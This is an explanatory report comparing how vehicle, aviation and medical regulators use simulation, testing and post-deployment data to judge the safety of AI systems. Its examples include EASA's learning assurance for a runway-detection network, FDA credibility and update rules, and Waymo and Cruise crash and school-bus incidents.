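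Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer an audited argument to a fixed list of tests. A delivery vehicle in a suburb and a lorry on a motorway face different dangers, so the same tests could be too easy for one or irrelevant to the other. Regulators would have to rewrite the list as the technology changed. Developers could also tune their software to the listed tests, as they can with a public benchmark. The international carmakers' association welcomed the UN rules, partly because they work across countries with different approval systems.

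Critics reply that a flexible rule is hard to enforce. The American campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has long called for minimum federal performance requirements, including a "vision test" to show that a driverless car can detect and respond to other road users. An authority can fail a car on such a test without having to out-argue the company's engineers, who will nearly always know more about the system. Anyone can also compare two cars that took the same test.

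Fixed limits also have gaps. The EU's rule for a pedestrian in full view applies only up to 60 km/h, so it would not have covered the Uber crash in Tempe, where the car approached Elaine Herzberg at about 70 km/h. The EU's general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions would have covered it, but that is a flexible requirement. Passing a list of manoeuvres does not establish a crash rate either, because the authority learns nothing from it about situations missing from the list.

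A limit on the death rate would cover every situation, but nobody can measure the rate before the car goes on sale. A manufacturer that claims to meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ has to defend its simulator, traffic model and sampling method, so the authority still has to judge an argument.

Limits for manoeuvres and a stated rate are therefore both worth having. Limits are useful where a failure is clearly unacceptable, such as hitting a pedestrian in full view at 40 km/h. A stated rate is useful because evidence from the road can later contradict it, which is much harder to do with "no unreasonable risk".

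The critics have a stronger case on disclosure. Under the UN rules, manufacturers present their safety case to an authority, and outsiders may never see it. The Commission's proposals for the second phase include rules on keeping shared monitoring data confidential. A company could publish its acceptance criterion, its claimed failure rate and the assumptions behind its traffic model without revealing its source code or sensor data, which are worth protecting. Outsiders could then catch a doubtful assumption that the authority had missed, like the unusually wet weather assumed in the OpenPilot study.

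### Can an authority check a simulation?

Spot checks are good at finding widespread errors but often miss rare ones. Suppose an authority reruns 30 randomly chosen scenarios from a safety case. If one in ten of the safety case's results is wrong, the authority has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 3%. When the safety case concerns very rare failures, errors this infrequent can completely change its conclusion.

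Checking which scenarios were tested matters as much as checking the results, because every reported result can be correct even if the dangerous cases were left out. Norden and colleagues proposed an arrangement for testing proprietary cars in which an authority could choose its own conditions. This would reveal whether the reported scenarios had left out dangerous cases, but not whether the simulator was accurate.

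New business models and software designs will make regulators' work harder. A supplier may sell one driving system to several carmakers, and Britain has raised the possibility of approving such systems separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments, but Britain warns that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements. Its concerns include the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and of finding the cause of a crash. An assessor is very unlikely to reproduce a failure if the company that built the system cannot.

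A Dutch proposal would rely even more on process. It would add an audited management system for AI, covering training data, model development and software changes, so that regulators could avoid testing the AI in each product and re-approving model updates. Companies that retrain their networks often would have much less paperwork. But an audit of how a company manages updates cannot show that a car with a particular update still brakes for pedestrians. Under this proposal, the company would usually have to run those tests itself.

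## What aviation and medical regulators require

For decades, aviation authorities have relied on audits of the development process because their safety targets for software are too strict to check by testing. Medical regulators rely much more on results from patients. Both accept simulation for some purposes, but they differ on which ones.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

In a large airliner, the permitted failure rate depends on how severe the outcome would be. A catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A hazardous failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people on board, may happen up to once in ten million hours. For a major failure, which mainly adds to the crew's workload, the limit is once in 100,000 hours.

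The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

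Engineers can often calculate whether hardware meets a target failure rate. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because software fails from design errors rather than wear, and every copy has the same errors. Testing can't show that software meets the target either, since the test in Butler and Finelli's example would take over a million years with one copy.

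Aviation regulators assign software a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. The main software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. These include tracing code to requirements and having independent people check the work. Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The case for the method is that engineers consider it thorough and that airliners built this way have a very good safety record.

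### EASA's W-shaped process

A neural network can't meet the objectives that depend on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), proposes a substitute called learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. EASA's version is a W, because engineers test the network after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's computer.

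Engineers first set requirements for the network and its data. They list the conditions in which the network must work, including sensor properties such as brightness and contrast. They then collect data that covers those conditions and divide it into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to choose between versions. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any examples with the other two.

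After training, the developer has to estimate how much worse the network could perform in service than it did in development. Statistical learning theory gives a limit on this gap:

gap < √{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *n*},

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complex a pattern the network can fit, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Suppose *d* is 250,000, which was the number of parameters in NVIDIA's small steering network. Guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point would then take about 31 billion training images. EASA accepts that such limits are often useless for large networks and allows a developer to use a large test set instead. By a standard formula, about 15,000 independent test images would give the same margin at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. But one percentage point is still a very coarse margin for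 a safety-critical system.

The developer also checks that the trained network is stable when its inputs contain noise, and robust in conditions such as fog. It has to measure performance across every pair of operating conditions. With eight conditions divided into five bands each, there are 700 pairs of bands, compared with 390,625 full combinations. Testing pairs makes the work feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a steep approach and a wet runway are all present.

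In the next stage, implementation, engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, sometimes with less precise arithmetic to save computing power, and repeat the tests there. EASA notes that graphics processors need new guidance because the timing of their calculations can be hard to predict. A final review, called "verification of verification", checks that the earlier tests covered all the requirements and operating conditions.

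EASA initially ruled out learned components that contain level A or B items or that continue learning in service. It said it excluded level A and B items because it has little operational experience with the guidance and because nobody has yet established how to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels.

### The evidence for a landing aid

The concept paper applies parts of this process to a visual landing system developed by the Swiss company Daedalean. A camera in the nose of a small aircraft photographs the runway, and a neural network locates the runway's four corners. Conventional software works out the aircraft's position from these corners and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The system only gives advice, and only in daylight and good visibility.

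Wrong advice close to the ground could contribute to a hazardous failure, even though this sounds like a low-criticality use. On an airliner, that risk would normally require level B software, which EASA doesn't yet accept for learned components. US guidance for the smallest single-engine aircraft is less strict, allowing one hazardous failure per 100,000 hours and accepting level C software.

The evidence begins with images in which people have marked the runway corners. Reviewers check a sample of the markings. The developer divides the images by runway, so that the test set includes runways that are not in the training data. A separate group prepares the test set and leaves it unmarked until testing, so that the developers cannot tune the network to it. In flight tests, evaluators compared the system's output with satellite positioning and, where available, a radio landing system.

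EASA allows developers to fill gaps in the data with simulated images, but says that test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of normal flight. For example, a developer could render a dangerously low approach to avoid the risk of flying one to collect images. Rendered images of ordinary approaches, even in large numbers, would not make up for a lack of real ones.

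The tests then have to support a claim about failures per hour. If the system processes ten images per second and badly misplaces the runway in one image in 10,000, it makes an average of 3.6 such errors per hour of use. A conventional filter compares successive positions and can reject a sudden jump, and the system switches off its guidance when it detects an unfamiliar image or high uncertainty. The filter is much less useful if the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway in every image for ten seconds. The probability of a dangerous failure therefore depends on whether errors occur in consecutive images, as with the missed detections in Innes and Ramamoorthy's braking study.

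Daedalean's example is an uncertified demonstration. The project reports did not include a complete list of requirements, and the flight tests used ordinary, uncertified computer hardware.

### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA's concept papers are not law. Its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The consultation was to last three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general specifications to each part of aviation. EASA's (2026) account of its AI work, prepared for a September conference, lists the first notice but not the second.

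EASA also published a draft third edition of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved more cautiously than EASA. Its 2024 roadmap sets no dates for AI milestones, whereas EASA said in its own roadmap that it expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024). Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a path to certification early in development.

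Both authorities would benefit from an agreed industry standard. A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on one for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Committee slides from August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is published, a European applicant can use the concept paper as a guide but has to agree the details with EASA for each project.

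### Why medical devices still need patients

Engineers can measure an aircraft's wing and calculate its lift quite accurately. Doctors are much less able to predict how a particular patient will respond to a treatment, and patients vary far more than aircraft of the same type. A diagnostic device's performance also depends on its users, who may take poor images or ignore a correct result.

Medical regulators want to know how a device performs on real patients, but the amount of evidence they require varies greatly. For many AI devices that read scans, stored images with known diagnoses are enough. A device that makes a diagnosis without a doctor needs more evidence. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, its developer enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The device correctly identified about 87% of those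 with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

Testing in clinics can reveal problems that tests on stored images miss. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, observed nurses in Thailand using a similar system from Google. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because some clinics took them in rooms that were not dark enough. To simulate this problem, developers would first have needed to know how common dim or blurred images were.

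### Credibility in proportion to risk

Simulation is well established for predicting the physical behavior of medical devices, such as whether a stent will crack or an implant will overheat in a scanner. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40 (2018) gives companies a way to decide how much evidence a simulation needs. It defines model risk as a combination of model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the simulation rather than other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

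Suppose a company simulates blood flow through a heart pump to check whether the pump damages red blood cells. If the company uses the results only to choose which of three prototypes to test with real blood, an error wastes some time and money. If it uses them instead of blood tests for a pump that will support patients for years, an error could kill people. Although the simulation is the same, the second use needs much stronger evidence, such as comparisons with several real pumps at the speeds patients will need.

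V&V 40 lists 13 credibility factors, including numerical error and the number of physical samples used for comparison. The company sets a goal for each factor and justifies it by the model risk. The FDA adopted the same approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). It recommends that companies plan the evidence, judge whether it would be adequate, and judge again once they have the results. The guidance covers models based on physics or biology, but not standalone models that learn from data. A simulator used to test a neural network may therefore fall within the guidance while the network itself does not.

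Like the EU's vehicle regulation, V&V 40 sets no universal accuracy threshold, but it makes it harder to treat simulation as minor support when the decision depends on it. The earlier safety case for cut-ins depended mostly on simulation, and a wrong answer could be fatal, so under V&V 40 its credibility report would have to meet the strictest goals. The weak point is that the company makes the first judgement of how much the simulation influences the decision, and it has a commercial reason to rate that influence low.

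### Trials with simulated patients

Researchers at the FDA ran an imaging trial without patients or radiologists to test whether tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, shows lesions better than an ordinary mammogram. Badano and colleagues (2018) described the trial in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography Using an In Silico Imaging Trial*.

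The researchers generated 2,986 virtual patients with a realistic range of breast sizes and densities, and inserted lesions into some of them. A physics program simulated both kinds of X-ray, and software replaced the radiologists. They measured how often the software rated a randomly chosen image with a lesion as more suspicious than one without. This probability was 0.059 higher with tomosynthesis, or about six more correct rankings in every 100 pairs.

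The simulated trial favoured tomosynthesis, as had an earlier trial with real women and radiologists that a manufacturer ran to obtain FDA approval. The agreement is encouraging, and the simulated trial exposed nobody to radiation. But the researchers knew the human result before they started the simulation, and the FDA had based its approval on the human result. A simulated trial would provide stronger evidence if it predicted a human result before anyone knew it.

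The FDA went further in 2008, when it accepted a diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin systems. The simulator had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Researchers who developed a controller this way still had to test it on people to show that it worked. In *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, Kovatchev and colleagues (2010) tested one on 20 adults in hospital, and episodes of low blood sugar at night fell from 23 to five.

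### Approving updates in advance

A company that retrains a medical network may need new FDA clearance for each significant change. The FDA can instead approve specified updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Suppose a company wants its eye-disease detector to work with a second camera. Its plan might require the company to show with 95% confidence that the retrained version detects at least 85% of patients with the disease. If the new version really detects 90%, the company needs test images from about 280 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of passing. The company can use the plan to release the new version without a new application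 only if it passes.

The plan should also limit repeated attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests ten such versions, each on fresh data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same test images would instead risk overfitting, as with a public benchmark.

The FDA's review of update plans is stricter than the Dutch proposal to audit how vehicle companies manage changes, because the FDA sees the tests and pass marks for each type of update before it agrees to the plan. Changes not covered by the plan still need a new review, and a plan can't authorise a new medical purpose for the device.

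### How the EU AI Act reaches each field

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These apply directly, alongside existing medical device law, to medical devices that contain AI and must be assessed by an outside body. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under aviation and vehicle law. NPA 2025-07 is part of this process for aviation.

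The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Obligations for aircraft landing aids and driverless cars will instead start when the rules for their own fields take effect.

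MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) objects that the May negotiations exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. The trade body wanted a single set of rules within medical device law. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 may still remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

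### What a simulation result may replace

| Field | What simulation may replace | What still has to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Most scenario runs, if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible | Some track and road tests, and monitoring after approval |
| Learned aircraft components | Some training data, and test data that would be dangerous or impractical to collect | Ideally, most of the test data |
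| Medical devices | Some laboratory and animal tests, and occasionally part of a human trial | Usually, evidence from patients or their images when the claim is about medical benefit or diagnosis |

EASA prefers real test data, with one exception. A surrogate model, which is a network trained to imitate a slower, high-fidelity simulation, may be tested entirely on data from that simulation. This is reasonable because the network is only claimed to give the same answers as the simulation. Someone must still show that the simulation accurately represents the aircraft.

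Aviation relies on simulators much more heavily for training pilots. An experienced pilot can learn to fly a new type of airliner entirely in a top-grade simulator and first fly the real aircraft with passengers on board, supervised by a training captain. The simulator must first match flight-test recordings within published limits. Even these simulators used to reproduce full stalls poorly, partly because manufacturers had little flight data from stalls. The FAA later required better stall models for stall training.

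Nobody has comparable recordings of everything a car's camera might see or every way a patient might respond. Engineers can trust a car simulator to a similar degree for braking on a dry road, where they can measure the real car thoroughly. To validate a simulation of a pedestrian in low sun or a patient with an unusual illness, developers often need the same data they hoped to avoid collecting.

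## Checking safety after deployment

When an authority approves a driverless car, it accepts a forecast of how often the car will crash in traffic that nobody can fully describe in advance, often while running software that the company has not yet written. Once the cars are in service, engineers can compare the forecast with the actual crash rate. Waymo, which has driven the most driverless miles in the United States, describes its crash data as "post-deployment validation" of the safety case it made before release.

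### From an event on the road to a new release

Each car records its sensor data and what its software did. The company picks out crashes, near misses and human takeovers, and reports the events that the law requires. Engineers reconstruct an event in simulation, change the software, rerun the tests and release a new version. The cars then record data on that version, and the process repeats.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how reconstruction in simulation can show whether a human takeover prevented a crash. The simulator starts with the car's position and speed just before the takeover, feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software and calculates where the car would have gone. If that path meets the recorded path of another road user, engineers may also have to model how that person would have reacted.

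The result of reconstructing a crash depends on where the reconstruction starts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl who had run into the road near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That comparison supports a claim about braking, but it doesn't settle whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there while children were arriving at school.

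### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven in five urban areas up to the end of June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals come from a standard calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact.

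| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| an airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the areas where the cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

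Waymo then weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. For the any-injury benchmark only, it also raises the human rate to account for crashes not reported to police, which US government researchers estimate make up 32% of injury crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection to Waymo's safety analysis is that the company did it itself. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. But no federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, so everyone who calculates a Waymo crash rate relies on Waymo's own mileage figure. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms the severity, and lists cases without a report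 as unknown.

Without the under-reporting adjustment, the any-injury reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use the adjustment.

Injury rates can also make robotaxis look safer than they are, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

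The record still provides little evidence about deaths. In its results to December 2025, Waymo gave no separate figure for fatal crashes because it had driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. Human drivers on comparable city streets are in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million. By the RAND formula, a fleet would need to drive about 560 million miles to show that it had halved that rate. Waymo had driven just over 220 million by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 560 million around the end of 2027.

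### Checks by outsiders and insurers

The figure for fatal crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In a preprint, *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with under-reporting differently. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and kept the 22% in which they judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police.

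Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Some of the detailed results are based on very few crashes. For example, the cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be from about 60% lower to nearly four times as high.

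This study can also be used to test the objection that Waymo drives on easier roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of crashes involving human drivers. However, Waymo compares its San Francisco cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which is weighted towards the busy districts Waymo serves. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got 1.27. The under-reporting adjustment explains only a small part of this fivefold gap, most of which probably comes from the choice of streets.

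Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about half the lower human figure. This comparison is unfavourable to Waymo because it counts every injury alleged after a Waymo crash but only police-reported injuries for human drivers. The size of the improvement in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but it is substantial even against the lower human figure.

Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so the study is not fully independent.

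There is much less evidence on other operators because they publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of similar severity involving driverless Cruise cars, and ten involving Zoox vehicles in any mode of operation, but could not calculate a rate from either count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated the total mileage of all American autonomous vehicles by assuming that Waymo drives between 49% and 68% of it. On that basis, incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to a change in reporting rules, since NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025.

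*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA, and it doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types. It can't show which companies are safer, because if one company's cars crashed twice as often as another's in every kind of situation, the two would have the same mix.

### Simulated forecasts and the later record

Waymo used simulation to study fatal crashes before its cars had driven enough miles to provide much data on them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) collected records of fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo ran its robotaxi service. They reconstructed how each vehicle moved before impact in 72 of these crashes, then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software and simulated the crash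 again.

The result depended on which driver the software replaced. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and no crash occurred. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three were much the same as before, and in each, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

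Software that keeps to speed limits and can't be impaired by alcohol will avoid many of the errors that start fatal crashes, so a clean result in the first role is less impressive than it sounds. The 2026 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), added a higher standard for the responding role, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and the model human removed 84%. Most of the benefit therefore came from paying attention, although the software left less than half as much risk as the model human.

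Scanlon and colleagues warned that the Chandler study was not a complete estimate of safety. They ran each simulation once, without varying the uncertain details of the crash. Like crash records in general, the sample also can't reveal mistakes that a driverless car makes but people seldom do.

Real crashes have matched one part of the forecast. The simulations suggested that the car's main weakness would be other drivers hitting it from behind, and Waymo's injury crashes have fallen least in front-to-rear collisions, by 48% compared with 96% at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

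That agreement is about a pattern, not a rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments" that estimate collision rates before release, so the company has had estimates it could check after deployment. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a check. In its public data, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, not with its own forecasts.

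The check would be easy to run. At the current rate, the fleet has about 15 airbag crashes per quarter, and random variation would usually leave the count between about 7 and 22. If Waymo published its simulated crash rate before a release, three months of driving would show whether the forecast was wrong by a factor of two or more. The comparison would also be the most direct evidence available of a simulator's credibility, which regulators now judge largely from documents.

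### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on the external investigation that Cruise commissioned and a redacted technical analysis. The robotaxi's software did not recognise that a woman was about to be hit in the next lane, and it lost track of her after the first impact. When it began to pull over, it did not take into account that the car had just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. Pulling over is normally a safety measure, intended to get a stopped car out of traffic.

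The system was clearly at fault, and its loss of tracking resembles the Uber crash in Tempe, where the software also discarded a pedestrian's tracking history. The test scenarios may have been at fault too. Tests designed around avoiding a collision can easily leave out what the car does afterwards, and a simulation that ended at first contact would not have included the dragging, however realistic its physics and images were.

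Cruise's organisation made the mishap worse. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that Cruise could have required a remote worker's confirmation before a car moved after hitting a pedestrian. Remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the crisis team had to work it out for itself the next morning, and Cruise did not volunteer the information to regulators. The company stopped its driverless operations that month, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. Withholding the information may be the most damaging failure for the feedback loop, because regulators can't learn from an event they don't know about.

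### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. During 2025, cameras on buses in Atlanta and Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past. Waymo finished a software update on 17 November and the next month filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. By late January, the Austin school district had counted at least two dozen violations that school year, including at least four after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

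One of the later cases was a different kind of failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the NTSB's preliminary findings, which also record five other vehicles passing the same bus.

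In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 171 million in all the years before, so the rate per mile could have fallen while the number of incidents grew. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also notes that the total count is not public.

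The investigations are still open, so any diagnosis is provisional. A stopped school bus is a foreseeable scenario, but Waymo's tests may have covered too few versions of it. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". In the January case, the system included a remote assistant. A simulation built on the assumption that remote staff answer correctly would have passed that run, because the car stopped and asked for help.

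The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo refused. It argued that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin before the district reported a reduction. That comparison means little without the rate of violations per encounter with a school bus for both groups.

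None of these violations would appear in a crash record. The public learned of them because the buses carried cameras.

### Testing an update

After changing the software, engineers rerun old tests to check that nothing has become worse. This is called regression testing. Waymo keeps a database of thousands of scenarios in which a car must brake or steer urgently and, according to Scanlon and colleagues, considers adding every collision it observes. Most of these tests have to be simulated. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) points out that a large set of track tests would take too long to repeat for every release.

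The total number of failures is not enough to judge an update. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 5,000 scenarios and the new one fails 15. If the old version passed five of those 15, the update may have introduced new problems even though the total fell. Engineers need to examine those five individually, and rerun them in case the difference came from random variation in the simulator.

Simulation tests can miss rare faults. If an update makes the car fail at one school bus in 1,000, a random set of 300 bus scenarios has only a 26% chance of including a failure. With 3,000 scenarios, the chance is 95%. But if all the scenarios use the same few light patterns, they will miss a fault triggered by a different pattern, however many times the engineers run them.

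### How soon a fleet reveals a problem

If an update doubles the crash rate, detecting the change with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes enough driving to expect about nine crashes at the old rate. The table applies this to Waymo's current rates, assuming every car gets the update at once.

| Crashes involving | Miles needed | Fleet driving 17 million miles a month | Fleet driving 1 million miles a month |
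|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 13 million | 3½ weeks | 13 months |
| an airbag in any vehicle | 31 million | 8 weeks | 2½ years |
| serious injury or death | 810 million | 4 years | 68 years |

The first column of times roughly reflects Waymo's situation in mid-2026, and the second reflects that of a much smaller operator. If a company first releases an update to a tenth of its cars, it exposes fewer people to a bad update but waits ten times as long for the same evidence. Since developers may release several updates within eight weeks, they need to track more frequent events in addition to crashes, such as hard braking and traffic violations.

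Developers can also check a repair quickly when the situation it addresses is common. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the figure is 3,000, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars commit violations at fewer than one bus in 10,000, provided that someone would notice every violation.

Outsiders have to wait longer for results. Waymo published its results to the end of March almost three months later, on 24 June. Its headline figures combine all its driverless miles, across many versions of the software, which can hide a recent change in the crash rate. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

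Subtracting an earlier edition of the data from the latest one shows more recent crash rates. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, the record grew by about 100 million miles and included Atlanta for the first time. Injury crashes fell from 0.71 per million miles in the earlier data to about 0.61 in the added miles, while airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to 0.32. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The number of confirmed serious-injury crashes stayed at three, although police reports still to come could raise it.
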